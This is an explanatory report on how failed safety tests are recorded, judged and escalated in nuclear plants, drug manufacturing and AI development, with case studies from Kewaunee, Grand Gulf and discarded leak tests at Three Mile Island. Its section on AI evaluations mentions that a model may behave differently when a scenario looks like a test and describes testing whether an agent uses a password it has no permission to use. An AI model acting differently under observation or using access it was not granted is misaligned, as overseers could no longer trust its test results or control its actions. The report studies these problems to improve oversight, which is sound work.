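# Documenting and escalating failed safety test results in high-hazard industries and AI development

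## What counts as a failed safety test and what should happen to the result

A safety test checks whether equipment, a product or a system meets its safety requirements. Nuclear plants test pumps and valves, drug manufacturers test samples from their batches, and AI developers test models before releasing them. When a test fails, the organisation has to record the result, decide whether it can keep operating, find the cause and tell the people with the power to intervene. Industries with long experience of serious accidents have written rules for each of these steps.

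Suppose a reactor has a standby pump that feeds water to the steam generators when the normal supply stops. Engineers have calculated that the pump must deliver at least 200 gallons (about 760 litres) a minute to carry heat away in an accident. That figure is the acceptance criterion, the limit set before a test that separates a pass from a failure. If a technician runs the pump and measures 185 gallons a minute, the test has failed. Drug manufacturers call a test result that falls outside its acceptance criterion an out-of-specification result.

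Several things now have to happen, some of them at once. The technician records 185 and reports it. Someone with the authority decides whether the plant may keep running, perhaps for a limited time because a second pump is available. Engineers look for the cause. If they can show that the flow meter was reading low, they may set the failed result aside because the test was at fault, which is called invalidation. If the pump has worn, they take corrective action by repairing it, checking similar pumps for the same wear and changing whatever let it go unnoticed. Someone also has to escalate the result, which means passing it to a person who can stop work or to an outside body such as a regulator.

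### Bad equipment, a bad test or a bad limit

If a pump is required to reach 200 and a test reads 185, the pump may be weak, the test may have measured it wrongly, or the requirement may be wrong. These explanations are easy to confuse because the reading is the same in each case, but each calls for a different record.

When a test finds a weak pump at a US nuclear plant, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* requires the plant to identify and correct the failure promptly. If the failure is significant, the plant must also find the cause, act to prevent a repeat and report all of this to management. The record therefore has to include the reading, the cause and the repair, and it should cover other equipment with the same fault. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same reasoning to medicines in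 *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). A company that has already rejected a batch must still investigate, because the problem may have affected other batches.

A bad test needs a stricter record because the organisation is asking everyone to disregard a failure. FDA accepts invalidation only where someone observed and documented an event in the test that can reasonably explain the result, such as damage to a tablet during handling. The laboratory keeps the original data, explains the error and corrects its source. FDA also expects laboratory errors to be fairly rare. Frequent errors are likely to come from poor training, badly maintained instruments or careless work, so a long run of invalidated results should worry a manager about as much as a run of failures.

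According to *Operability Determinations* (2019), a manual for inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, a plant that can't explain a failed pump test must declare the pump inoperable before recalibrating its instruments and repeating the test. If a gauge is obviously broken, the technician can halt the test and fix it. A plant that retested before declaring the pump inoperable could keep testing until the pump passed and then disregard the earlier readings. The drug industry calls this "testing into compliance," and both the NRC and the US Food and Drug Administration reject it.

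A wrong limit is harder to notice because inadequate equipment usually passes the test. In *Use of Nonconservative Acceptance Criteria in Safety-Related Pump Surveillance Tests* (1997), the NRC warned operators that several plants had been judging pumps against limits looser than their own accident calculations. At the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin, the licence basis required 200 gallons a minute from each auxiliary feedwater pump, but the test procedure accepted 160. All of the plant's auxiliary feedwater pumps turned out to be performing below the licence requirement.

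An industry code let a pump lose 10 percent of its performance before anyone had to act, and plants had adopted that allowance without checking it against the accident analysis for their own reactor. At Prairie Island, NRC inspectors found that the design could tolerate a loss of only about 4 percent. At Grand Gulf, a service water pump performed 5 percent below its earlier reference value after a rebuild, and the plant took the new measurement as its baseline. The 10 percent allowance was then calculated from the lower figure, so the pump could have passed at 118.8 pounds per square inch, although the accident analysis was based on 124.

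Repairing or retesting equipment does not correct a wrong limit. The record has to show where the number came from, why it is wrong and what replaces it, and someone has to review earlier passes, since some may have been failures. Sometimes the wrong limit is in a US reactor's technical specifications, the part of its licence that sets operating limits, required tests and the actions to take when a limit is not met. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then expects the plant to impose a stricter limit at once and apply promptly to change the licence, as it explained in *Dispositioning of Technical Specifications That Are Insufficient to Assure Plant Safety* (1998). One plant found that the licensed water level in its ultimate heat sink, the body of water that takes away the plant's heat, might be too low to cool all the emergency equipment in an accident. It told operators to keep the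 level higher and drafted an application to change the licence, but put off submitting it. The plant never reported the problem, and the NRC learned of it about a year later.

A test limit can also be stricter than the licence requires. The NRC then lets a plant set a new one, but only after an analysis shows that the weaker pump can still do its job. Until then the pump counts as failed. The analysis has to come first because changing the limit is probably the most tempting way to get a failing pump to pass. It requires neither a repair nor a claim that a gauge was faulty.

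### Who decides

The person who ran the test knows the most about how it went but should not decide alone what the result means, partly because their interests may bias their judgment. A technician who made a mistake may want to hide it, and one under pressure to finish may wrongly blame a failed result on a testing mistake. The technician may also not know enough to interpret the result. A flow meter reading doesn't show whether 200 was the right limit, or whether the same part has worn in three other pumps.

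The FDA has the analyst keep the test material and inform a supervisor. The supervisor checks the method, calculations and instruments without assuming a cause. The company's quality unit, which approves or rejects drugs, decides what happens to the batch.

At reactors, by contrast, a licensed senior operator on the shift decides whether there is reasonable assurance that equipment can perform its safety function. This decision is called an operability determination. Engineers may prepare the evaluation, but the NRC holds the senior operator responsible for approving it. The senior operator understands the whole plant and is there when the result comes in, but also works for the company that wants the plant running. The Code of Federal Regulations counters this by requiring quality assurance staff to have direct access to management and enough independence from cost and schedule to raise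 problems.

### Four questions for any failed result

Four questions bring out what an organisation did with a failed result, whether it runs a reactor or trains AI models:

1. Did anyone record the result?
2. Who decided what it meant?
3. What happened to operation in the meantime?
4. Whom did the organisation tell outside its own walls?

The Code of Federal Regulations requires a test record to identify who took the data, the type of observation, the result, whether the result was acceptable, and what action followed any deficiency. If the record contained only the number 185, a later reader could not tell whether anyone had evaluated it.

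The question about operation is included because organisations can otherwise avoid deciding by calling a result "under investigation" and carrying on as before, which in practice treats it as a pass. The NRC rules this out for equipment that the technical specifications cover. While the plant needs a pump's safety function, for example, the pump is either operable or inoperable. Drug companies face less pressure to decide, at least before release, because they can hold a suspect batch in a warehouse while people debate the result.

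The duty to tell outsiders becomes more urgent after a product is released. US regulations give the maker of an approved drug three working days to report information about a distributed batch that fails its specification. The FDA treats an out-of-specification result as reportable unless the company shows within those three days that it is invalid.

An organisation can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. The plant with the low heat sink recognised its problem and had its operators work to a safer level. But it told nobody outside the plant, so the regulator could not check whether the new level was high enough or whether other plants had the same flaw.

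### Safety culture in plants and laboratories

Written rules leave much to the judgement of the people who apply them. That judgement depends partly on safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation weighs safety against its other goals. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, which took effect in 2011, defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff commit to emphasising safety over competing goals. It lists nine traits, several of which bear directly on failed tests, including prompt identification of problems, a questioning attitude and an environment in which staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The commission had issued a separate policy on retaliation in 1996, after workers at the Millstone plant suffered reprisals for whistleblowing.

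An auditor can more easily check whether the reading of 185 reached the senior operator that day, and what the operator did next, than judge how much a manager cares about safety. How an organization handles failed results is therefore some of the better evidence an outsider is likely to get about its culture.

Operating plants and research laboratories also treat surprising readings differently. A plant runs a known process for years, within limits that engineers fixed before it opened, so a surprising reading is a deviation that somebody has to explain. A laboratory keeps changing its process and has few fixed limits, partly because nobody yet knows where they should lie, and a surprising reading may be exactly what the experiment was meant to produce. A good researcher who gets one will often vary the conditions and try again, which would look a lot like testing into compliance if done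 on a plant's safety pump. Real organisations mix the two types. AI developers change their methods from one model to the next, as a laboratory would, and then run the finished model as a service for very large numbers of people, which is more like operating a plant.

### What a safety test of an AI model is

Developers use the phrase "safety test", or more often "evaluation", for three different things.

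A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous if someone wants it to. Testers might give the model access to a mock company network with known weaknesses and count how often it breaks in. They often remove the model's trained refusals beforehand so that they don't mistake a refusal for inability.

A behaviour test measures what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Testers might give an AI agent (a model that operates software by itself) a routine office task, leave a password within reach that it has no permission to use, and count the runs in which it uses the password.

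A safeguard test checks whether a model's protections hold. These include the refusals trained into it, the filters that screen requests and answers, and the limits on who gets access. Testers act as attackers and try to extract a dangerous answer.

Of these, the safeguards test is most like the pump, because a barrier either holds or needs repair. When a model scores high on a capability test, there may be nothing to repair. The hazard has grown, and the sensible response is stronger safeguards, narrower access or no release. Many leading developers set out their intended response in a frontier safety framework, their published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. They give test results in a system card, the report they publish with a model.

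Bad capability tests also tend to make an AI model look safer than it is, because broken tools or unclear instructions make it seem less capable. The result is a false pass, and people seldom investigate a pass. Behaviour tests have a related weakness, because a model may act differently when a scenario looks like a test.

A larger difficulty is that many AI safety tests have no agreed acceptance criterion. Engineers can calculate the requirement of 200 gallons a minute from how much heat a reactor gives off after shutdown and how much water will remove it. There is no accepted way to calculate the probability of real damage from a 40 percent success rate against mock networks. Developers therefore write their own thresholds, often in words, such as "a model that would substantially help a novice to build a weapon", and someone then has to judge whether a set of scores meets the threshold.

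The scores also depend heavily on how testers obtain them. Nuclear plants usually prescribe how to configure a system for a surveillance test, the periodic test that a reactor's licence requires, and the NRC points out that the acceptance criterion is based on that configuration. An AI model's score can shift with the wording of the prompt, the tools available, the number of attempts and the computing time. Two honest teams can report quite different scores for the same model, so a limit means little unless it specifies the test set-up.

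Behaviour tests can also miss failures that are rare per run but frequent once a model is widely used. Suppose a model misuses a password once in every 10,000 runs. A test of 1,000 independent runs has about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). If customers then start ten million runs a day, there will be about 1,000 incidents daily. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the password gives access to, and there is no standard for deciding. Tests also become less useful over time. Once most new models score near the maximum, developers move to a harder test, and any limit that people had begun to agree on for the old test no longer applies.

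A developer can still write down a threshold and a set-up before it runs a test. FDA similarly tells drug laboratories to set the maximum number of retests in advance. A written threshold may be wrong, as Kewaunee's was, but other people can check it. Without one, whoever reads the score decides only then what counts as a failure.

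## How a US nuclear plant handles a failed equipment test

A US reactor's licence sets the minimum acceptable performance for safety equipment. When equipment falls below this minimum, federal regulations require the plant to shut down the reactor or take a remedial action that its technical specifications permit, according to the NRC's *Operability Guidance*. A failed surveillance test is usually the clearest evidence that equipment has fallen below the minimum.

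NRC inspectors judge a plant's response using Chapter 0326 of their inspection manual, *Operability Determinations*. The NRC added this guidance to the manual because its staff had applied earlier advice inconsistently (NRC, 1991). It rewrote the guidance in 2019 and still listed that edition as current on 28 August 2026 (NRC, 2026). The chapter advises inspectors, while a plant's legal duties come from its licence and federal regulations.

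### Clear failures and doubtful readings

When equipment fails a surveillance test, the plant must declare it inoperable at once. The NRC considers the equipment clearly inoperable, as it would a motor that had lost power, so nobody needs to make an operability determination. An industry code for pumps and valves allows time to analyse test results, but the NRC does not accept that as a reason to delay the declaration. The plant must declare a pump inoperable as soon as someone recognises that a reading is out of range, and the time allowed for repair starts with that declaration.

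Many problems are less clear. A technician may find an oil leak, or a supplier may warn that some of its relays are defective. The senior operator on shift then has to judge whether the problem could seriously affect the equipment's function in an accident and, if so, whether there is still good evidence that the equipment would work.

The senior operator starts from what the NRC calls the presumption of operability. Once a senior operator has declared equipment operable, it is reasonable to assume it stays operable until contrary information appears. The presumption ends when a problem has a "substantive" effect on the equipment's function, or would be expected to have one in an accident. A question, a worry or a minor defect does not end it. The equipment may still be operable after the presumption ends, but the plant has to give further grounds for continuing to use it.

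Those grounds must give reasonable assurance that the equipment can perform its safety function. The NRC describes this as a high degree of confidence, but not certainty, and does not set a percentage. Equipment can remain operable after it becomes more likely to fail, as long as there is still a high degree of confidence that it will work. The evidence may come from analysis, a full or partial test, operating experience or engineering judgement.

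However, the senior operator cannot dismiss a defect by arguing that the accident is unlikely. An emergency pump exists for an event that will probably never happen, so that argument could excuse almost any defect in it. The NRC therefore tells plants to assume the accident occurs and ask whether the equipment would work.

A passed test does not always justify keeping the reactor running. Lochbaum (2013), in *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)*, gives the example of a damaged cooling system for a room that houses an emergency generator. Workers test it in January, when the air outside is 18°F (about −8°C) and the equipment in the room is idle. The room stays a degree or two below its temperature limit. This result would probably not justify running the reactor, because the same system might have to cool the room in July with the generator at full load. However, Lochbaum thinks a plant would be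 justified in continuing to operate after missing a six-monthly test that requires a reactor shutdown, if the equipment has always passed by a wide margin.

Because the NRC recognises no state between operable and inoperable, the senior operator has to decide with incomplete information. The NRC's guidance separated an "immediate" determination from a later "prompt" one until a 2019 rewrite removed the distinction (*Change Notice 19-032*, 2019). The NRC now expects plants to assess a problem without undue delay, collect any missing facts that could change the answer, and then decide promptly. If later evidence contradicts a decision that equipment is operable, the plant must declare the equipment inoperable.

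### An emergency generator that starts too slowly

A reactor needs electricity after it shuts down, because pumps must keep cooling the fuel. The power normally comes from the grid, and emergency diesel generators take over if the grid fails. A typical plant has two, here called A and B, each supplying its own set of safety equipment. The NRC's *AC Sources* (2001), written for reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, describes how a generator starts automatically when voltage drops in its part of the plant's electrical system, then supplies that part with power.

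The limits in this example come from the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, a template that plants with Westinghouse reactors adapt to their own design. About every six months, staff start each generator from its standby condition. Within 10 seconds, it must reach at least 3,740 volts and 58.8 hertz (the American grid runs at 60). Plants can replace some of the template's numbers, including the 10 seconds, with their own.

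Suppose that generator A takes 13 seconds to start in a test at 9:00 on a Monday. The licence limit is 10 seconds, so the senior operator declares A inoperable, even if an engineer believes, perhaps correctly, that the reactor could survive a three-second delay. The following deadlines then apply.

| Deadline | Hours since the failure | What the plant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | 1 | Check that power is available from the grid, and repeat the check at least every 8 hours |
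| Monday 13:00 | 4 | If a safety pump on B's side is already out of service, declare the matching pump on A's side inoperable too |
| Tuesday 9:00 | 24 | Establish that B does not have the same fault, or start B successfully |
| Thursday 9:00 | 72 | Return A to operable condition |
| Thursday 15:00 | 78 | If A is still inoperable, have the reactor shut down, though still hot |
| Thursday 21:00 | 84 | Have the reactor cooled to a lower temperature range |

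The four-hour rule covers a combination of outages that is easy to miss. Suppose a cooling pump on B's side is out for maintenance when generator A fails its test. The matching pump on A's side still works on grid power, but it would have no reliable supply if the grid failed. The plant could then lose that cooling function altogether, even though only one generator and one pump were out of service.

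The 24-hour rule exists because A and B may share a weakness. They may burn fuel from the same delivery or contain the same worn part, and the same crew may have maintained both. The plant can rule out a shared weakness by investigating or by starting B. If the manufacturer recommends it, the template lets plants use a gentler start for this check, in which the engine idles and speeds up gradually. This reduces wear but cannot show whether B reaches full speed in 10 seconds. A plant worried about slow starting, as in this example, would need a fast start or a good understanding of what went wrong in A.

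The plant gets the full 72 hours only because B still works. If B turns out to be slow as well, the plant has two hours to get one of the generators working. If it can't, it has six hours to shut down the reactor and twelve to cool it to the lower range. With one generator and one of the two required grid connections out, the NRC template allows 12 hours for repair. With three or more of the required power sources out, the plant must begin shutdown action within an hour.

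Some plants have NRC approval to allow more time for repairs based on a calculation of the risk at that moment, but the failed equipment still counts as inoperable.

Meanwhile the crew cannot simply retest diesel A until it passes, and has to find and correct the cause of the slow start before testing again. The NRC warns that repeated testing may amount to "preconditioning", or improving the condition of equipment before or during a test so that it passes. An engine that has just run is warm and freshly oiled, so a second start is poor evidence of how it would start from standby in a real blackout. The template permits oiling the engine before a start, but the engine must still start from standby.

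Suppose mechanics find a sticking fuel control and replace it on Tuesday evening. The plant may return A to service under special controls solely to test it. If A now reaches voltage and frequency in 8 seconds, the senior operator can declare it operable, and the remaining deadlines lapse. If the mechanics had finished on Monday night, the 24-hour duty to check B would have lapsed too, even though B might contain the same sticking part. Someone would then have to investigate that possibility without a licence deadline.

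### A hot bearing in a test that otherwise passes

The manual gives the example of a generator bearing that runs hotter than usual during a surveillance test. If the generator otherwise passes, no failed surveillance settles whether it is operable. The senior operator may conclude that the temperature has no substantive effect and that the presumption of operability still holds.

An NRC inspector might disagree after finding, for example, that the temperature has been rising from test to test without anyone noticing, or that the manufacturer's manual sets a temperature limit for the bearing below the plant's alarm point. The NRC expects the inspector to bring credible technical evidence like this, which the plant has not already considered, rather than a general sense of unease.

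In the NRC template, the regular test under load lasts at least an hour, but in a real emergency the generator could have to run for much longer. A bearing that is only warm after an hour could seize on the second day. Anyone could recognize the slow start as a failure by comparing 13 seconds with the 10-second limit, but noticing the bearing problem depends on somebody looking up the earlier readings.

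A plant can also keep weakened equipment in use by taking a compensatory measure, an interim step until the repair is complete. For the bearing, this might mean monitoring its temperature more closely so that the plant can act before the generator becomes inoperable. Compensatory measures can also make inoperable equipment operable again. The NRC wants them to be simple and documented, and to place little extra burden on operators.

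The conditions are stricter when a person has to do something that normally happens automatically, such as opening a valve. The plant should have a written procedure and trained staff before it relies on manual action. It must also consider how long someone would need to reach the valve and whether radiation, heat, noise or darkness would hinder them. Manual action can't replace the automatic protection that keeps the reactor within its safety limits, and the plant should end the arrangement promptly once the automatic system works again.

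An operability determination should be detailed enough for a specialist in the relevant field to understand its basis, which lets an independent reviewer disagree with it later. Much less documentation is required when the senior operator decides that the presumption of operability still holds. The plant then follows its own procedures, and the record may be a line in a log or a ticked box. NRC inspectors are expected to ask for the reasoning if it is unclear. But if the senior operator dismisses the hot bearing as trivial, there may be little on paper to show why, and a mistake at this stage would be hard to find later.

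### From repair to corrective action

Declaring A inoperable and repairing it deals with the immediate safety problem. The corrective action programme is meant to keep the fault from coming back. Under this programme, the plant records problems, ranks them, finds their causes and tracks repairs. Its legal basis is Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in which the NRC lists 18 criteria. Four of them bear directly on a failed test.

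Criterion XI, which covers test control, requires the plant to have a written procedure that includes the acceptance limits, and to run the test with adequate instruments in suitable conditions. The 10-second limit therefore had to be in the procedure before Monday morning. After the test, someone has to document and evaluate the 13-second result.

Criterion XV covers parts that do not meet requirements. The mechanics have to label the old fuel control and normally keep it apart from good stock, so that nobody reinstalls it by mistake. Someone with assigned responsibility then decides whether to reject it, repair it, rework it or accept it as it is. The plant also has to notify the affected groups.

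Criterion XVI requires plants to correct problems promptly and to find the cause of significant ones, so plants have to rank them. A large plant records thousands of problems a year, including burnt-out lamps and missing signatures, and could not investigate them all in depth. Staff usually screen each new report within a few days. The most serious problems get a full root cause analysis, those in the middle get a shorter one, and the plant simply fixes the rest. Ranking a problem too low can be a serious mistake, because nobody then looks for a deeper cause.

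The analysis for generator A might find that the fuel control stuck because its lubricant had dried out. It might then trace the dried lubricant to a six-year service interval, which came from the manual for an older model. Replacing the part fixes only the stuck control. The plant also has to correct the interval and look for other equipment serviced on the same schedule, which would include generator B.

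A plant then needs to check whether the correction worked. The fast start on Tuesday evening showed that the new part was good, but not that the new servicing interval was right, since the old part had also worked well when it was new. For a useful check, the plant would set the measure in advance, for instance that both generators start within 10 seconds in the next four six-monthly tests, with no upward trend in start times. That would take two years, which is one reason such checks are easy to forget.

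Criterion XVII requires the plant to keep records that people can identify and retrieve. All the later steps depend on these records and fail if someone throws away the original result, as operators at Three Mile Island did with leak tests in 1978 and 1979. Under the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2026), inspectors follow up selected problems every year, and the agency sends a team every three years.

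### When the plant must tell the NRC

Section 50.72 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires licensees of operating reactors to call the NRC within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. Section 50.73 requires them to submit a written licensee event report, covering the cause and the corrective action, within 60 days of discovering the event.

Many failed tests lead to neither. If A fails on Monday, B works and A is back by Tuesday, the plant usually has nothing to report under these two sections, because it never lost the ability to supply emergency power. The position changes if things go worse:

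- If the plant cannot repair A in time and operators begin the shutdown that the technical specifications require, they must call the NRC within four hours of starting it. Completing the shutdown also makes a written report due.
- If B is slow as well, the plant may have lost a safety function. That normally means a call within eight hours and a written report.
- If the evidence shows that A had been too slow for several weeks, the plant was operating in a way that its technical specifications prohibit. It then owes a written report even though it repaired A within a day of finding the fault.
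- If the plant declares an emergency, it must notify the NRC within one hour, after alerting the state and local authorities.

These rules require a report when a function is lost, whereas drug makers have to report a distributed batch that fails its specification even if nobody has been harmed. The difference is reasonable up to a point, since a reactor has a second generator if one fails, while a patient who takes a bad tablet has no such backup. But the NRC may never receive a formal report of a single slow generator start. It relies instead on inspectors at the plant, who can read the operators' logs and the corrective action records.

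Part 21 of Title 10 addresses the risk that a part that fails at one plant is also installed at others. It applies to suppliers as well as plants. A company that discovers a possible defect in a safety component generally has 60 days to evaluate it, or to send the NRC an interim report if it needs longer. If the defect could create a substantial safety hazard, the company must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days of finishing the evaluation. That person has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report.

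A plant that receives a Part 21 notice has to consider its own equipment. According to the NRC, the presumption of operability may be lost if the notice names the plant and the plant has installed the defective part. A failed test at one company can therefore lead another plant to question whether its equipment is operable, although two months or more may pass first.

### Does the presumption of operability favour keeping the reactor running?

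A critic could say that these rules favor keeping reactors running. A reactor earns its owner money only while it runs. Equipment counts as operable until someone shows a substantive problem. Even an NRC inspector's doubts do not change its status unless the inspector produces evidence that the plant has not already assessed. Anyone who wants to stop the reactor therefore has to supply the evidence, and the company holds most of the data they would need.

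Plants presume that equipment is operable partly because the opposite presumption would be unworkable. Thousands of components at a plant have some minor defect or open question at any time. If each one made equipment inoperable, reactors would shut down constantly, and shutdowns carry their own risks. The NRC can temporarily excuse a plant from a licence condition when compliance would force a shutdown that has no corresponding safety benefit or that would come during a storm that has already weakened the grid. Staff might also hesitate to record small problems if every entry could stop the plant.

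The presumption also does not cover equipment that has failed a surveillance test, and inspectors check plants' judgements about whether equipment is operable. Under the NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), they review at least 13 cases a year at most single-reactor sites, 17 at two-reactor sites and 20 at three-reactor sites. (A functionality assessment is a similar judgement about equipment outside the technical specifications.) Inspectors are allotted 87 to 113 hours a year for a single-reactor site, or about six or seven hours a case. They look for cases where the plant considered only the obvious symptom or made an overly favourable assumption. If an inspector and a plant cannot agree, the inspector takes the dispute to NRC management.

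Lochbaum gives two cases in which this worked. At the Oconee plant in South Carolina, inspectors found that the company's answer about one reactor was wrong and that the same problem affected the other two. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, they found that the company had not considered every situation in which the equipment might have to work. Their intervention also led to a recall of the defective part from other plants. Lochbaum was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has often criticised the NRC, so his praise carries some weight. But two cases don't show how many wrong answers inspectors missed, and in both, the company's first answer supported continued use of the equipment.

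The reply is therefore fairly strong for problems that reach a written determination, because an outsider can read the reasoning and challenge it. It is weaker for problems that the senior operator screens out beforehand, because these leave the least documentation. An inspector who never hears of the hot bearing can't ask about its temperature last year. The presumption seems necessary for running a plant at all, but how safe it is depends on how reliably the plant notices trends.

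### Changes proposed in 2026

The NRC is revising many of its reactor rules. On 1 July 2026 it issued a 553-page proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, following a May 2025 presidential order to overhaul its regulations. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal contains 17 measures and its subjects include quality assurance. NRC chairman Ho Nieh described the aim as "optionality", meaning that companies could choose among regulatory routes. If the NRC applies that to quality assurance, existing plants could perhaps keep their present programmes while others adopt an alternative.

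Nieh said the NRC was aiming for the commissioners to review a final version of the proposal around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Another proposal covers reactor licensing, decommissioning and the oversight of operating plants. The public can comment on it until 9 November 2026, according to *NRC Fixes Typo in Nuclear Testing Guide Start Date*, a page from PRIA, a service that tracks federal regulations. Neither proposal changes a plant's duties unless the NRC adopts it as a final rule and that rule takes effect.

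## Discarded leak tests at Three Mile Island, 1978–79

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, control room crews for the Unit 2 reactor routinely threw away failed results from a test for leaks in the reactor's cooling system. They were still doing this on 28 March 1979, when Unit 2 had the most serious accident at any US commercial nuclear plant.

Harold Hartman, a control room operator, told the NRC about the leak tests two months later. The agency took until 1988 to settle who was responsible.

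### How the test worked

Water under high pressure carried heat away from the reactor in a closed loop, and water from a makeup tank replaced whatever the loop lost. Operators measured total leakage by calculating how much water the system held, then repeating the calculation an hour later and taking the difference. They subtracted the leakage they could account for, such as water escaping past a leaking valve into a collecting tank. The remainder, called unidentified leakage, was more worrying because it could be coming from a crack in the pipes or vessels that held the coolant.

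Unit 2's technical specifications limited unidentified leakage to 1 gallon (3.8 litres) a minute. If leakage exceeded this, the plant had to reach hot shutdown within 24 hours of detecting it, according to Hayes (1984), in *Three Mile Island Nuclear Generating Station Unit 2*, a report from the NRC's Office of Investigations. Operators had to run the leak test at least once every 72 hours while the reactor ran steadily. Under the procedure, they were to avoid adding water during the test and to enter the amount of any they had to add.

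Suppose 2.6 gallons a minute are leaking from an unknown place. The system loses 156 gallons in an hour and fails the test. If an operator adds 100 gallons during that hour and doesn't enter the addition, the measured loss is only 56 gallons, or 0.93 gallons a minute, and the system passes while still leaking at the same rate.

In its inquiry into Hartman's claims, the NRC found at least 11 tests between 18 September 1978 and 28 March 1979 in which someone had added water without entering it and a result that should have failed had passed (Martin, *Hartman Allegation Investigation Summary*, NRC, 1983). Hayes gives the number as ten, out of about 165 tests that the NRC examined. Nobody the investigators interviewed admitted adding water to falsify a test.

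Hartman and three other operators told the NRC that they had added hydrogen to influence test results, although two of the four denied that they had meant to falsify records. Crews regularly added hydrogen to the makeup tank to protect the pipes from oxidation, but the gas could also make the tank's instrument show more water than the tank held. Adding it worked best near the end of the hour-long test, when it raised the final reading. If total leakage was high, the effect of an earlier addition could disappear before the test ended.

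### A test that nobody believed

The limit of 1 gallon a minute equals 60 gallons over an hour-long test. If the operators' measurement of the water is off by 60 gallons at either the start or the end, the result is off by the full limit. Martin found that random errors in the results were routinely larger than that, so a tight system could fail the test or a leaking one could pass.

The computer program that calculated the result also had a systematic error, which made it overstate unidentified leakage by more as leakage from known sources increased. One or both safety valves on the pressurizer, the tank that controls pressure in the loop, were leaking before the accident, and the test became harder to pass as the accident approached. Hand calculations didn't help because they had similar faults.

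The crews could see that something was wrong because the test results fluctuated and did not match the plant's other instruments. Joseph Logan, who became superintendent of Unit 2 in December 1978, later told investigators that managers had discussed the problem at their daily meetings. He said they had no other data showing an unidentified leak, and it was obvious to him that the testing programme was faulty, but nobody pursued the fault aggressively.

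Operators had also merged two separate rules. The 72-hour rule set the longest permitted gap between tests, while the shutdown rule applied as soon as any test showed too much leakage. The crews took the two together to mean that they needed one good result every three days. On that reading, a failed test only meant that they had not passed yet, so throwing the sheet away would have seemed harmless.

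It is unclear how innocent this misreading was. According to an order in the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances* (1988), a hearing board later concluded that virtually everyone in the operations department shared it. But at least two operators believed that crews discarded failed tests to keep them from NRC inspectors, who might have shut the plant down. Operators who thought a failed test did not require a shutdown would have had less reason to hide it. Perhaps some of them did not believe the misreading but found it convenient.

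The written procedure required operators to repeat the test after an excessive result, check whether someone had added or removed water without accounting for it, and, if so, record what had invalidated the measurement. The plant also had to keep records of all leak tests for five years. Crews repeated the tests but did not explain the excessive results or keep the records. At least three operators believed their supervisors expected them to continue testing until the computer produced an acceptable number.

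The test was so erratic that operators could usually get a passing result by repeating it. If a leaking system had a 30 percent chance of passing each attempt, ten attempts would produce at least one pass about 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97), and ten attempts fit easily into three days. The NRC now rejects this practice, called testing into compliance.

The hearing board found that crews had discarded at least half of the tests. The discarded results were the best evidence of what was wrong with the test. If engineers had plotted several months of failures against leakage from the safety valves, they would probably have seen the two rise together and suspected the program. Without those records, the plant had little evidence beyond complaints, and operators kept using a test they had good reason to distrust. Martin concluded that managers had known of some of the errors and had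 not acted on them in time.

### An inspector finds the failures, October 1978

On 19 October 1978 the NRC's resident inspector saw several failed leak tests on the shift supervisor's desk, at least one of them signed. Operators told him they had been unable to get a good result for two days. They had kept the reactor running because they thought they had three days to get one.

The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, sent the NRC an event report the same day. The company acknowledged that unidentified leakage had reached 2.6 gallons a minute and that the crew had not taken the action the plant's licence required. It blamed a misunderstanding of the technical specifications and said that data-entry errors had made the leakage look worse than it was. It also reported that the leakage had been back within the limit since 7:35 a.m. on 18 October.

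That claim rested on a test result of 1.2939 gallons a minute, above the limit of 1. A handwritten note on the sheet, reportedly by Unit 2's supervisor of operations, rounded the result down to 1 and approved it. The company had therefore told its regulator that the problem was over based on another failed test. Hayes adds that this sheet was not among the plant's recorded tests, and that investigators had to retrieve it from the litigation file of the parent company, General Public Utilities. The resident inspector had at first accepted the rounding of results, but the NRC later reversed that approval and the plant stopped rounding.

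In its event report, Metropolitan Edison also promised to instruct its staff to act at once whenever a limit was not met. According to its records, it had done so by 5 March 1979, four and a half months later. The operators investigators interviewed denied that anyone had told them to act at once or to keep failed results. Martin concluded that the company had not adequately done what it had promised.

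The inspector had come across one bad episode, and the company's response addressed only that one. He would have learned little by checking the files for earlier failures, because the NRC's later review found no result above the limit in the official records. That run of passes should have looked odd, because the test's random errors were larger than the limit and ought to have produced frequent failures even in a reactor with no leak.

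### Failed pump tests at the same plant

Hartman also complained about tests of the emergency feedwater pumps, the standby pumps for the steam generators. He said the pumps often missed their acceptance criteria and that engineers then set new reference values so the same performance would pass.

Investigators confirmed that the pumps had often failed, but found that the company's engineers had analysed the failures, documented the analysis and dealt with the problem properly. Where the engineers had changed a reference value, the change met the industry code. Hartman's suspicion was reasonable, because a new reference value can conceal a declining pump, as one nearly did at Grand Gulf, but the records did not support it.

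The pump tests also had many faults. Until August 1978 the plant used a pressure instrument that did not meet the requirements of its own test procedure. The procedure told operators to shut off both trains of emergency feedwater at the same time, and it allowed too long a delay before they declared a failed pump inoperable. On at least three occasions staff left required information out of the record. Even so, staff kept the failed pump test results, while they threw away the failed leak test results.

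The difference, which poor measurement alone does not explain, more likely arose from who handled a failed test and what they could do about it. A failed pump test went to engineers outside the control room, whose job was to find out what it meant. They could repair the pump or show by analysis that a new reference value was justified, and either course gave them a reason to keep the reading. A failed leak test stayed with the crew, who could not repair the computer program. Their only approved alternative to a passing result was to shut down the reactor because of a number they thought was wrong.

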